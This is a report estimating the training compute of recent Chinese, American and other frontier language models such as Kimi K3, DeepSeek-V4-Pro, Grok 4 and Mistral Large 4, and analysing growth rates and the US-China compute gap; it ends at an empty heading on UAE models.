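An estimate of K3's training compute from the launch post alone would have been too low by half, even with the right number of tokens, because it would have left out the parameters that every token uses. From the dimensions in Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, each expert has about 33 million parameters, so 16 experts in each of 92 layers come to about 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so active parameters are mostly in the attention layers and in two shared experts per layer, which process every token.

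The number of tokens is still unknown. Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* ("Understanding Kimi K3's pre-training"), an article by Tencent's technology desk, reports that Moonshot disclosed neither the total tokens nor the chip-hours, nor which chips it used or how many. What can be calculated is the cost of each trillion tokens:

6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP

The run therefore passes 10²⁵ FLOP at 16 trillion tokens. Other models' token counts give an idea of the plausible range.

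| Tokens | Comparison | K3's pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 trillion | As many as A.X K2 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 15.5 trillion | As many as Kimi K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 30.5 trillion | As many as K2 and K2.5 together | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 33 trillion | As many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 40 trillion | Enough to match Doubao-pro's compute | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |

If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, the run took almost exactly the same compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The total would be lower only if Moonshot trained K3 on less text than K2, which is possible if it ran short of compute, as SK Telecom did with A.X K2. But Moonshot had already used about 30 trillion tokens to train K2 and K2.5, and a model with three times as many active parameters would normally benefit from more data. A total between 1 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP seems most likely.

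What little outsiders have said about Moonshot's hardware is compatible with this estimate. Wallstreetcn guesses in its article that the company had several thousand H100-generation chips or their equivalent. At DeepSeek-V3's 35% utilization, 5,000 H800s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in just under ten weeks. Moonshot claims that it made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, but this doesn't change the estimate because the claim concerns how much the model learned from each operation.

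Attention should add less to the formula's result than it did for DeepSeek-V3, where it added at least an eighth. Of K3's 93 attention layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token. *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of operations this takes. With K3's dimensions, the result is about 0.8 billion per token for all 69 layers, compared with 208 billion for one forward pass through the parameters. The other 24 layers compare each token with all earlier ones, which adds another 2–3% on texts of 8,000 tokens. Moonshot started training at about that length and increased it to a million in four stages, according to Diogenes's study notes, *Kimi K3*. Only the stages with much longer texts could change the total much, and such stages are usually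 brief.

Post-training is a bigger gap. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot trained nine specialist models, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Across training and evaluation, it created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model can attempt tasks. If each sandbox hosted one attempt of 50,000 tokens and Moonshot trained on all of them, generating and training on the tokens would have taken about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as another 3.4 trillion tokens of pre-training. The 50,000 is purely a guess, but the calculation shows that reinforcement learning for a model this size could use two-thirds as much compute as the whole DeepSeek-V3 run.

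### Different uses for the same compute

DeepSeek and Moonshot used their compute differently. Moonshot's K3 has 2.1 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so pre-training it takes 2.1 times as much compute per token. With 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer can train a model of V4-Pro's design on 33 trillion tokens or one of K3's on 15.5 trillion.

DeepSeek justifies its design by how the model is used after pre-training. Ordinary attention requires a lot of computation in long chains of reasoning and in tasks involving many documents or a large body of code. DeepSeek therefore replaced it with two mechanisms that require less. One merges the stored records of neighbouring tokens and looks up only the most relevant merged records. The other merges many more tokens into each record but consults every record. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3.2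 to produce each new token and 10% as much memory for the stored records, even though it has more active parameters.

Moonshot thinks developers of open-weight models have neglected pre-training. According to genaiassembling's summary of the K3 technical report, these developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning and for running models, while most of their base models have remained at around a trillion parameters. Better post-training of similar base models would make open-weight models more alike, while the best closed models pulled further ahead. The report cites DeepSeek-V4 and argues for increasing pre-training compute alongside compute for reinforcement learning and inference.

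K3's larger size also means that Moonshot needs more compute to serve customers. On short inputs, K3 needs about twice as many operations per token as V4-Pro. Genaiassembling reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions after the launch because it was short of compute, though a sudden rise in demand could have caused that even with a model that needed less compute. On long inputs, K3's summary layers reduce the memory for stored records. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, puts the requirement at about a quarter of what the same model would need with full attention throughout. DeepSeek's reduction is measured against a different baseline, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but DeepSeek's appears to be larger.

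The contrast between DeepSeek and Moonshot is easy to exaggerate. DeepSeek also enlarged its pre-training run about threefold, and V4-Pro has a third more active parameters than V3, though they make up a smaller share of the total (3.1%, down from 5.4%). Moonshot put a lot of work into processing long inputs more efficiently. Chen and colleagues report that one of its researchers said the team kept full attention in some layers because it had not yet found a better design and didn't want to change too many things at once. K3 is a larger model than V4-Pro, but its pre-training run used more compute only if Moonshot trained it on more than about 15.5 trillion tokens.

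### What developers publish

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and work out how many each token uses, but the files don't include the number of training tokens. An estimate of the model's training compute therefore usually depends on whether the developer published that number.

DeepSeek published the number of training tokens for both V3 and V4. For V3 it also published the chip-hours, which can be used to check the compute estimate. Moonshot published the token count for K2 and K2.5 but, according to Wallstreetcn, not for K3. It released K3's weights with much of the code and a 47-page report, but described its training methods in far more detail than the amount of training. Z.ai evidently published enough about GLM-4.5 for Epoch AI to give its compute estimate the highest confidence grade. For Alibaba's models, the estimate is graded "likely" for the open-weight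 Qwen3-235B-A22B but "speculative" for Qwen3-Max, which is available only through Alibaba's own service.

News coverage of a new model often gives only its total parameters, which are a much weaker guide to compute. In July 2026, Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* put Meituan's LongCat-2.0 at 1.6 trillion parameters and reported that MiniMax was developing a model with 2.7 trillion. Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max that month, according to Wallstreetcn. The Decoder gives 754 billion for Z.ai's GLM-5.1.

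Comparison with similar models can turn these totals into rough ranges for training compute. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 each have at least a trillion parameters and activate 3.1% to 3.8% of them. GLM-5.1 is closer in size to DeepSeek-V3, which activates 5.4%. The table uses these shares and an assumed 15 trillion to 36 trillion training tokens, roughly the range from DeepSeek-V3 to Qwen3-235B-A22B.

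| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters, by analogy | Training compute, by analogy (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 754 billion | about 41 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 | 1.6 trillion | 49–60 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 73–90 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| MiniMax's planned model | 2.7 trillion | 83–101 billion | 7 × 10²⁴ to 2.2 × 10²⁵ |

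These ranges are much weaker evidence than the operation counts for K2.5 and V4-Pro, and a developer's own figures for active parameters and tokens should replace them where available. The analogy could easily fail for a single model. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B activates 9.4% of its parameters, and if Qwen3.8-Max activates a similar share, the top of its range would rise to nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Still, the ranges make it plausible that several Chinese developers were training at around 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

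The public record is probably least complete for the largest runs. Epoch AI's two highest numerical estimates for Chinese models are for Doubao-pro and Qwen3-Max, which both come from big companies that sell access to their best models and have less reason to explain how they trained them. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's training compute is easier to estimate because they publish weights and technical reports. A list of well-documented runs will therefore tend to understate the most compute that any Chinese developer has used.

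## Fitted growth rates and the gap with the United States

The most often quoted growth rate for Chinese training compute is 2.9-fold a year, against 4.8-fold outside China. It comes from Epoch AI's January 2025 study, which doesn't cover the period after 2024, when most of the Chinese models described above came out. The size of the gap today depends on whether those rates still hold and on which American models are included in the comparison.

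### Epoch AI's regression

Epoch AI used a snapshot of its database from 7 January 2025 and counted a model as Chinese if at least one organisation behind it was headquartered in China. After dropping models without a date or a compute figure, it had 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. It then removed models that were only fine-tuned versions of another and kept those among the ten largest in their group at release. Limiting these to language and multimodal models released since 2018 left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

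Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI fitted a line to each group and let it bend once, with or without an upward jump, if this improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The non-Chinese line has no bend and shows compute growing 4.8-fold a year, doubling every 5.3 months. The Chinese line bends in October 2021 and shows compute growing 2.9-fold a year from then on, doubling every 7.8 months.

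The bend came a year before the first broad US chip controls of October 2022, so the controls can't have caused it. Chinese developers had been catching up from a low base, and growth that fast could not have lasted. In Epoch AI's table of notable models, Alibaba's PLUG used 3.6 × 10²² FLOP in April 2021, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan used 1.0 × 10²⁴ that December, nearly thirty times as much. That was slightly more than Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, which Microsoft and Nvidia had introduced two months earlier. The controls may have slowed Chinese growth later, but a line with only one bend can't show whether growth differed before and after they were introduced.

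Epoch AI also reports how the growth rates change with other reasonable choices.

| Method | China, growth per year | Outside China, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, preferred fit | 2.9-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Single largest model | 3.1-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Ten largest models, fit chosen by one statistical criterion alone | 3.5-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Ten largest models, shorter line segments allowed | – | 4.4-fold |

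The fit in the third row depends on a tie-break. Epoch AI ranked fits by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards closeness to the data and penalises complexity. When two fits scored almost the same, Epoch AI chose the one that better predicted models left out of the calculation, or the simpler one if both predicted about equally well. Without that tie-break, the Chinese line would jump in April 2021 and then rise 3.5-fold a year, and the non-Chinese line would bend in December 2019 and then rise 4.3-fold a year.

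China's training compute grows more slowly than that of the United States in every version of the fit. Under the preferred fit, the gap widens by 66% a year and nearly triples in two years. Under the alternative, it widens by only 23% a year and grows by half in two years.

The comparison group is all non-Chinese models, including French, Korean, Israeli and Saudi models as well as American ones. For January 2025, using this group instead of only American models makes almost no difference. Of the ten largest non-Chinese models in Epoch AI's table at that date, nine came from American developers, counting Google DeepMind as American. The exception was Mistral Large 2, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and replacing it with the next American model leaves the median unchanged. The same holds more recently. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up Epoch AI's estimates by country to August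 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute. The non-Chinese growth rate is therefore a fair proxy for the American rate at the frontier, though not a direct measurement of it.

### Extending the lines to December 2026

Epoch AI calculated that the Chinese line would take about two years to reach the level where the non-Chinese line stood in January 2025. At 2.9-fold a year, this implies a gap of

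2.9² ≈ 8.4 times

The "two years" is how long Chinese developers would need, at their slower growth rate, to reach the non-Chinese level. The non-Chinese line rises faster, so it had passed the Chinese level only about 16 months earlier. If the two years was rounded to the nearest half-year, the actual figure could be anywhere from 21 to 27 months, which implies a compute gap of about 6 to 11 times.

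From January 2025 to early December 2026 is 1.9 years. If both lines continued, the gap would now be

8.4 × (4.8 ÷ 2.9)^1.9 ≈ 22 times

The alternative fit starts with a lag of 1.5 years, which at 3.5-fold growth a year is a 6.5-fold gap, and the gap reaches only about 10-fold by December 2026. Switching between the two fits therefore changes the extrapolated gap by more than a factor of two, though the data barely distinguish them.

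Models released after the snapshot allow a rough check. Epoch AI's table of notable models runs to September 2025 and has enough entries to compare the ten largest runs in each group at both dates. The comparison below counts each pre-training run once and adds GPT-5, using Epoch AI's speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest non-Chinese run | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |
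| Largest Chinese run | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4-Plus) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (GLM-4-Plus) |
| Gap between the largest | 1.4 times | 14 times |
| Median of the ten largest, non-Chinese | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Median of the ten largest, Chinese | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Gap between the medians | about 7 times | about 7 times |

The gap between the largest runs grew tenfold in eight months, while the gap between the medians hardly changed because both medians roughly doubled. Doubling in eight months is about threefold growth a year, which matches the regression's rate for China but is well below its 4.8-fold rate for everyone else. However, eight months is a short period, and several large American models are missing from the September list, so their group's September median is probably too low.

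The 1.4-fold gap at the start is not a credible measure of what the two countries could do. It relies on GLM-4-Plus, which Z.ai released in August 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for that model, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is its highest for any Chinese model, but it labels the estimate low-precision. According to a much better-documented estimate, Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 a year later with an eighth as much compute. Without GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese run as of January 2025 would be ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which Epoch AI dates to October 2024, and the gap would be twofold.

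The fitted Chinese growth rate of 2.9-fold a year looks slightly too high for the start-ups' 2026 models. At that rate, a typical large Chinese run would have grown from the January 2025 median to about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2026. Kimi K3 probably took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between half and two-thirds of the trend value for spring 2026. Both are among the largest Chinese runs that outsiders can estimate, so they should lie above a line drawn through the middle of the top ten. The rate may still be right for ByteDance and Alibaba, whose 2026 models have no reliable compute figures.

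The same calculation for the non-Chinese group gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026. The gap has widened as the regression implies only if a typical large American training run now uses about as much compute as Grok 4 did. This is plausible, since Grok 4 is 17 months old, but no public estimate confirms it.

### Growth within single developers

Following one developer over time avoids the problem of companies entering and leaving the top ten, and shows how irregular the growth is. The table uses Epoch AI's figures, except for GPT-5 and the operation counts for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

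| Developer | Models | Period | Change in compute | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 to V4-Pro | 16 months from Dec 2024 | 3 times | 2.3-fold |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-Max | Sept 2024 to Sept 2025 | 1.9 times | 2.0-fold |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | July 2025 to July 2026 | 3 to 7 times (assumed tokens) | 3- to 7-fold |
| Z.ai | GLM-4-Plus to GLM-4.5 | Aug 2024 to Aug 2025 | one-eighth | fell |
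| xAI | Grok-2 to Grok 4 | Aug 2024 to July 2025 | 17 times | 22-fold |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5 | May 2024 to Aug 2025 | 1.7 times | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mar 2024 to Feb 2025 | 2.1 times | 2.1-fold |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B to Llama 4 Behemoth | July 2024 to Apr 2025 | 1.4 times | 1.6-fold |

DeepSeek has the best-documented series. Its training compute grew 2.3-fold a year between the two releases, or 2.1-fold if the end point is the June 2026 paper. The growth was uneven. Epoch AI gives 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, which is only a quarter more than V3 took a year earlier. Growth measured at the end of 2025 would therefore have been about 1.25-fold a year. Nearly all the growth came with the next pre-training run.

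Alibaba's rate depends even more on the starting point. Compute doubled in the year from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-Max. Measured from Qwen-72B, ten months earlier at 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it grew fourfold a year to the same end point, because Alibaba increased its compute sixfold between the end of 2023 and September 2024. The figure for Qwen3-Max is also speculative, so neither rate is very reliable by itself.

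Among the American developers, xAI increased its training compute far faster than the other three, which increased theirs by about twofold a year or less between the models listed. Two of the three runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's table are xAI's. The steep rise in the largest known run after 2024 is therefore due in large part to xAI, which started late and built a very large cluster quickly.

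This doesn't mean that American growth in general had slowed to Chinese rates. An earlier Epoch AI study, using data up to May 2024, found that the training compute of the largest models at leading companies had grown four- to fivefold a year, the same as at the frontier overall. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on which models they end with. According to the same table, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from February 2025, took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 5.5 times as much as GPT-4o nine months earlier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's flagship when it came out, but Sonnet is the middle size in the company's range. Epoch AI has no figure for the larger Claude Opus 4, released three months later.

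### Choosing the American model to compare with

The fall in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 complicates any comparison with China. GPT-5 was the better model and replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's flagship, but its estimated compute is about a third as large. That ratio is uncertain, because Epoch AI's June 2025 list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-5. American training compute appears to have fallen or stood still in 2025 if measured by the newest flagship, but to have grown tenfold if measured by the largest run.

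The next table shows how many times more compute each American model used than each Chinese one.

| Chinese model | GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025) | Grok 4 (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-pro (Oct 2024) | 2.6 times | 8 times | 20 times |
| Qwen3-Max (Sept 2025) | 4 times | 14 times | 33 times |
| GLM-4.5 (Aug 2025) | 15 times | 48 times | 114 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 7 times | 22 times | 52 times |

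Qwen3-Max came out within two months of both GPT-5 and Grok 4. Its estimated training compute is about 4 times lower than GPT-5's and 33 times lower than Grok 4's. All three compute estimates are speculative, so each ratio could be wrong by much more than the eightfold difference between them. But even with perfect estimates, the size of the gap would depend on which American model is used, because OpenAI and xAI made different decisions about how much compute to put into a single model.

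GPT-5 is the better reference point for how much compute the best models need. Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much compute but scores lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4 is the better reference point for how large a training run American companies can carry out, and the 33-fold gap is more accurate for that question. Public debate about export controls is usually about the second question, because controls limit what developers can do, but participants often quote ratios suited to the first.

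Comparing similar models makes the gap slightly easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1, the first major reasoning models from China and the United States. It estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and, very tentatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the additional training took relatively little compute. If that training took more, the gap was larger.

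The models compared should also have come out at about the same time. DeepSeek-V3 used about an eleventh as much compute as GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model when V3 came out, and V4-Pro used about a seventh as much as GPT-5. The gap may look narrower in the second comparison only because GPT-5 was more than eight months old when V4-Pro appeared. OpenAI had by then moved on to GPT-5.5, whose compute nobody outside the company knows. At fivefold growth a year, compute nearly triples in eight months, which is enough for the gap to have widened.

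In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so", but it had two reservations about the comparison. First, the models with the most compute aren't always the best. Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably got less out of their compute than other models of their size, and Doubao-pro may have too. Second, developers were all working out how to train reasoning models at the time, which improved capability more than most other innovations and makes the compute trend harder to interpret.

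Epoch AI's judgement that the gap has not grown dramatically fits the medians better than it fits the largest runs. If the judgement is right, the tenfold rise in the gap between the largest models during 2025 was mostly due to xAI's growth and a doubtful estimate for GLM-4-Plus. The preferred regression implies that the gap grew by about 90% between January 2025 and April 2026, which may or may not count as dramatic. The alternative fit implies about 30%.

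### What the missing models hide

The largest omissions from Epoch AI's database are now American. Its May 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and only a minimum for some earlier models. For example, Epoch AI lists GPT-4.1 as probably above 10²⁵ FLOP, because it outperformed GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by then.

Frontier growth rates published since then therefore contain little new information about the largest runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, still gives fivefold growth a year, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Yet the largest known run is still Grok 4, from July 2025. Had the frontier kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would by now be over 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and no public estimate comes close. Either the growth of the largest runs has slowed, or larger runs have taken place that outsiders have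 not been able to measure.

An older projection gives some idea of how many models could be missing. Epoch AI extrapolated its trends and expected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Its table to September 2025 lists three: GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Developers have had more than a year since then to train others, so the comparison doesn't prove that many are missing. But if even half the projected models exist, most models at this level have no public compute figure.

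The May 2026 table also has no figure for the Chinese models Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba), GLM-5.1 (Z.ai) and Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot). Epoch AI says its staff find models described only in Chinese harder to discover, though it believes this matters little for frontier models. For the period after 2024, ByteDance's and Alibaba's silence about their largest models is probably a more serious problem.

Missing American models make the gap look too small, and missing Chinese ones make it look too large. These errors are unlikely to cancel out, because almost every leading American model of 2026 is missing, while DeepSeek's model is well documented and Moonshot's is partly documented. The public record therefore probably understates the gap, though a very large undisclosed run at ByteDance could change that.

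The sample is also small. A regression on 49 Chinese models spread over about six years can show that growth was slower than elsewhere, but not whether it was 2.9-fold or 3.5-fold. Restricting the regression to the period since January 2025 would leave very few data points. Only four Chinese models released in 2025 and 2026 have a published figure or a plausible operation count of more than about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP: Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1 × 10²⁵), Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. One of these estimates is speculative and another assumes the number of tokens, so a slope fitted to the four points would be very uncertain.

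### The growth rates and gap that remain plausible

A reasonable estimate is that the compute used in Chinese training runs has grown two- to fourfold a year since the start of 2025. DeepSeek's growth is near the bottom of this range, the medians are in the middle, and the regression estimates of 2.9-fold and 3.5-fold also fall within it. Moonshot's training compute may have grown more than fourfold a year, but only if it trained Kimi K3 on more than about 19 trillion tokens. Growth of fivefold or more a year for Chinese developers as a group would require large runs in 2026 for which there is no public evidence.

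There is good evidence that American developers' training compute grew four- to fivefold a year until early 2025, but it is an assumption that growth continued at that rate. Much of the later evidence comes from xAI, and the rates for other companies range from less than twofold to more than fivefold a year, depending on the models chosen.

The gap between typical large runs in December 2026 is then a factor of 7 to 22. It is 7 if the 2025 medians are accurate and nothing has changed since, and 22 if the preferred regression has held for two more years. The alternative fit gives a factor of 10. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate of about 16 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That estimate falls within the range but does not confirm it, because it compares all the compute that leading developers in each country can use.

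The gap is probably wider for the largest single runs. Kimi K3 used 25 to 50 times less training compute than Grok 4, which came out a year earlier, and Doubao-pro used 20 times less. Compute figures for one or two of the closed American flagship models of 2026 would narrow these ranges more than better estimates for DeepSeek or Moonshot, whose training compute is already known to within a factor of about two.

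## Training runs in Europe, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf

Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, probably took about as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its training run may be the largest recent one outside the United States and China, although Mistral's Medium 3.5 could have taken more compute. The best-documented runs in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea used between a quarter and two-thirds as much as V4-Pro, and the best-documented run in Japan used about a twentieth as much.

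| Place | Model (developer) | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro used | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Large 4 (Mistral) | Oct 2026 | about 1.0 × 10²⁵ | about as much | 50 times as much |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B (public research institutions) | Sept 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 times | 80 times |
| UAE | K2-V2 (Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI) | Dec 2025 | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 times | 100 times |
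| South Korea | EXAONE 4.0 (LG AI Research) | July 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 times | 190 times |
| Japan | LLM-jp-4 8B (LLM-jp) | 2026 | 5.4 × 10²³ | 18 times | 930 times |

The figure for Large 4 is calculated from the number of chips and the training time, and the others by counting operations. Two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 15 trillion tokens. Public institutions in a small country have therefore completed a run that used nearly twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's.

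### Mistral from Large 2 to Large 4

Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about twice the estimate for Large 4. That looks rather high, because Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, all of them active, and would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. Epoch AI's figure for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released the same week, implies fewer than 16 trillion. If Large 2 was trained on as many tokens as Meta's model, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

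Large 3 followed in December 2025. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, it has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* gives no information on its pre-training data. If Mistral trained it on 15 trillion to 36 trillion tokens, the range assumed earlier for Chinese models, the training would have taken between 3.7 × 10²⁴ and 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

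Mistral's product names don't reliably indicate training compute. LabIndex's *Mistral Medium 3.5* describes the April 2026 model as having 128 billion parameters, all active. If so, training it would take 2.6 times as much compute per token as training Large 4, and 13 trillion tokens would be enough to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

Mistral Large 4 has 1.05 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, according to the documentation cited in Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026). Press coverage of the launch doesn't give the number of training tokens. Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that Mistral promised to describe the architecture, safety tests and post-training, but that list doesn't include the amount of training data.

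The hardware is better documented. Clubic reports that training took two months on about 4,000 Grace Blackwell chips, as does Capital's *Mistral AI lansează un model AI cu un trilion de parametri*, while Exame gives the number as 3,800. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on chips of the same generation, and each of them performed about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ useful operations a day. At that rate, Large 4 took

3,800 chips × 61 days × 4.5 × 10¹⁹ ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

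At 35% utilization, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵, which implies 54 trillion tokens, about 50% more than the largest count known or implied for any Chinese model discussed above. The lower figure is more plausible because it implies about 35 trillion tokens, close to the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, which also has 49 billion active parameters. Even that could be too high if the two months included a lot of reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently.

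Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral did three more weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview, before it released the weights. During those weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of multi-step work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. If Mistral kept using all its chips for training, those weeks added about a third to the chip time.

Mistral used a third to half as many chips as most Chinese labs, its co-founder and chief scientist Guillaume Lample says in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. This comparison probably overstates Mistral's disadvantage. By peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 3,800 Blackwell chips equal about 8,600 H100s, and many Chinese developers train on older or deliberately weakened chips. Wallstreetcn's guess for Moonshot was only several thousand H100-generation chips.

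Mistral is limited both by money and by the time it takes to turn money into working chips. It bought the Large 4 cluster with its Series B funding from June 2024. The chips it bought with its Series C funding, from September 2025, were still some weeks from delivery when Large 4 came out, Journal du Net reports. Mistral raised a further €3 billion in September 2026, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. Most of the money from these rounds cannot have affected any model Mistral has released so far.

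Mistral's next cluster should be much larger. IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*, a secondary source, reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris. At Large 4's rate per chip, these chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two months. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's highest estimate of training compute for any Chinese model, though Mistral also needs chips to serve customers.

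### South Korea's sovereign model programme

The South Korean government supports its developers through a competition. In August 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams for its sovereign AI foundation model project. "Sovereign AI" here means a country's ability to develop and run AI without depending on foreign companies. Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage led the teams. The ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after a first evaluation in January 2026.

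The compute budgets are small. SK Telecom, for example, trained A.X K2 with less than a sixth of the chip time that Mistral used for Large 4. It chose the model's size by calculating how many operations its chips could perform in the time available.

The run was also smaller than SK Telecom's previous one. A.X K1 has the same 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁴ for K2. K2 still scores more than 30 percentage points higher on some benchmarks, which the *A.X K2 Technical Report* attributes largely to better data. The report also expects further gains from training on more data, so SK Telecom still had a use for more compute when it ended the run.

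Most of that extra data would have been in English. In the first stage of pre-training, SK Telecom used 82% of its Korean web text (1.12 trillion of 1.37 trillion tokens) and 40% of its English text (3.68 trillion of 9.1 trillion). A developer that mainly wants a model to know Korean uses up the available text in a fairly modest training run, and additional compute then improves the model's general ability more than its Korean.

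Motif Technologies, another Korean developer, chose a smaller model and more text. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) gives 13.2 billion active parameters and about 12.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (13.2 × 10⁹) × (12.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP

Motif was trained with about 60% of A.X K2's compute, but on 50% more tokens. Korean text was again given extra weight in the training data, along with legal and financial material.

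LG AI Research did a larger training run than either company. Its EXAONE 4.0 model, from July 2025, has 32 billion parameters, all active, and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. These figures imply 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, about four-fifths of DeepSeek-V3's.

### Japan's open models

LLM-jp, a Japanese research consortium, develops models whose entire construction outsiders can inspect and repeat. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe an 8.6-billion-parameter model that the consortium pre-trained on 6.3 trillion tokens and then on another 4.2 trillion from an improved collection:

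6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (10.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP

A later training stage on 1.2 trillion tokens taught the model to answer questions and handle longer texts, and raised total compute to 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP. The consortium also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 3.8 billion active parameters on the same amount of text, using less than half the compute.

The small size is largely due to LLM-jp's aims. It wants a model that Japanese companies and researchers can adapt and run themselves, so it avoided unusual designs that common software doesn't support. It also rejected data built using OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama models, because those models' terms might restrict how others could use the resulting model.

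A popular collection of educational web pages failed this test because its creators had used a Llama model to select the pages. LLM-jp rebuilt the selection with Alibaba's openly licensed Qwen3-32B and applied it to 24.5 billion documents, which took 128 H200 chips about a day and a half. Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model would have taken the same chips about five months at 35% utilization, so the openness rules added very little computation, although they added a lot of work for the researchers.

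### The UAE's university models

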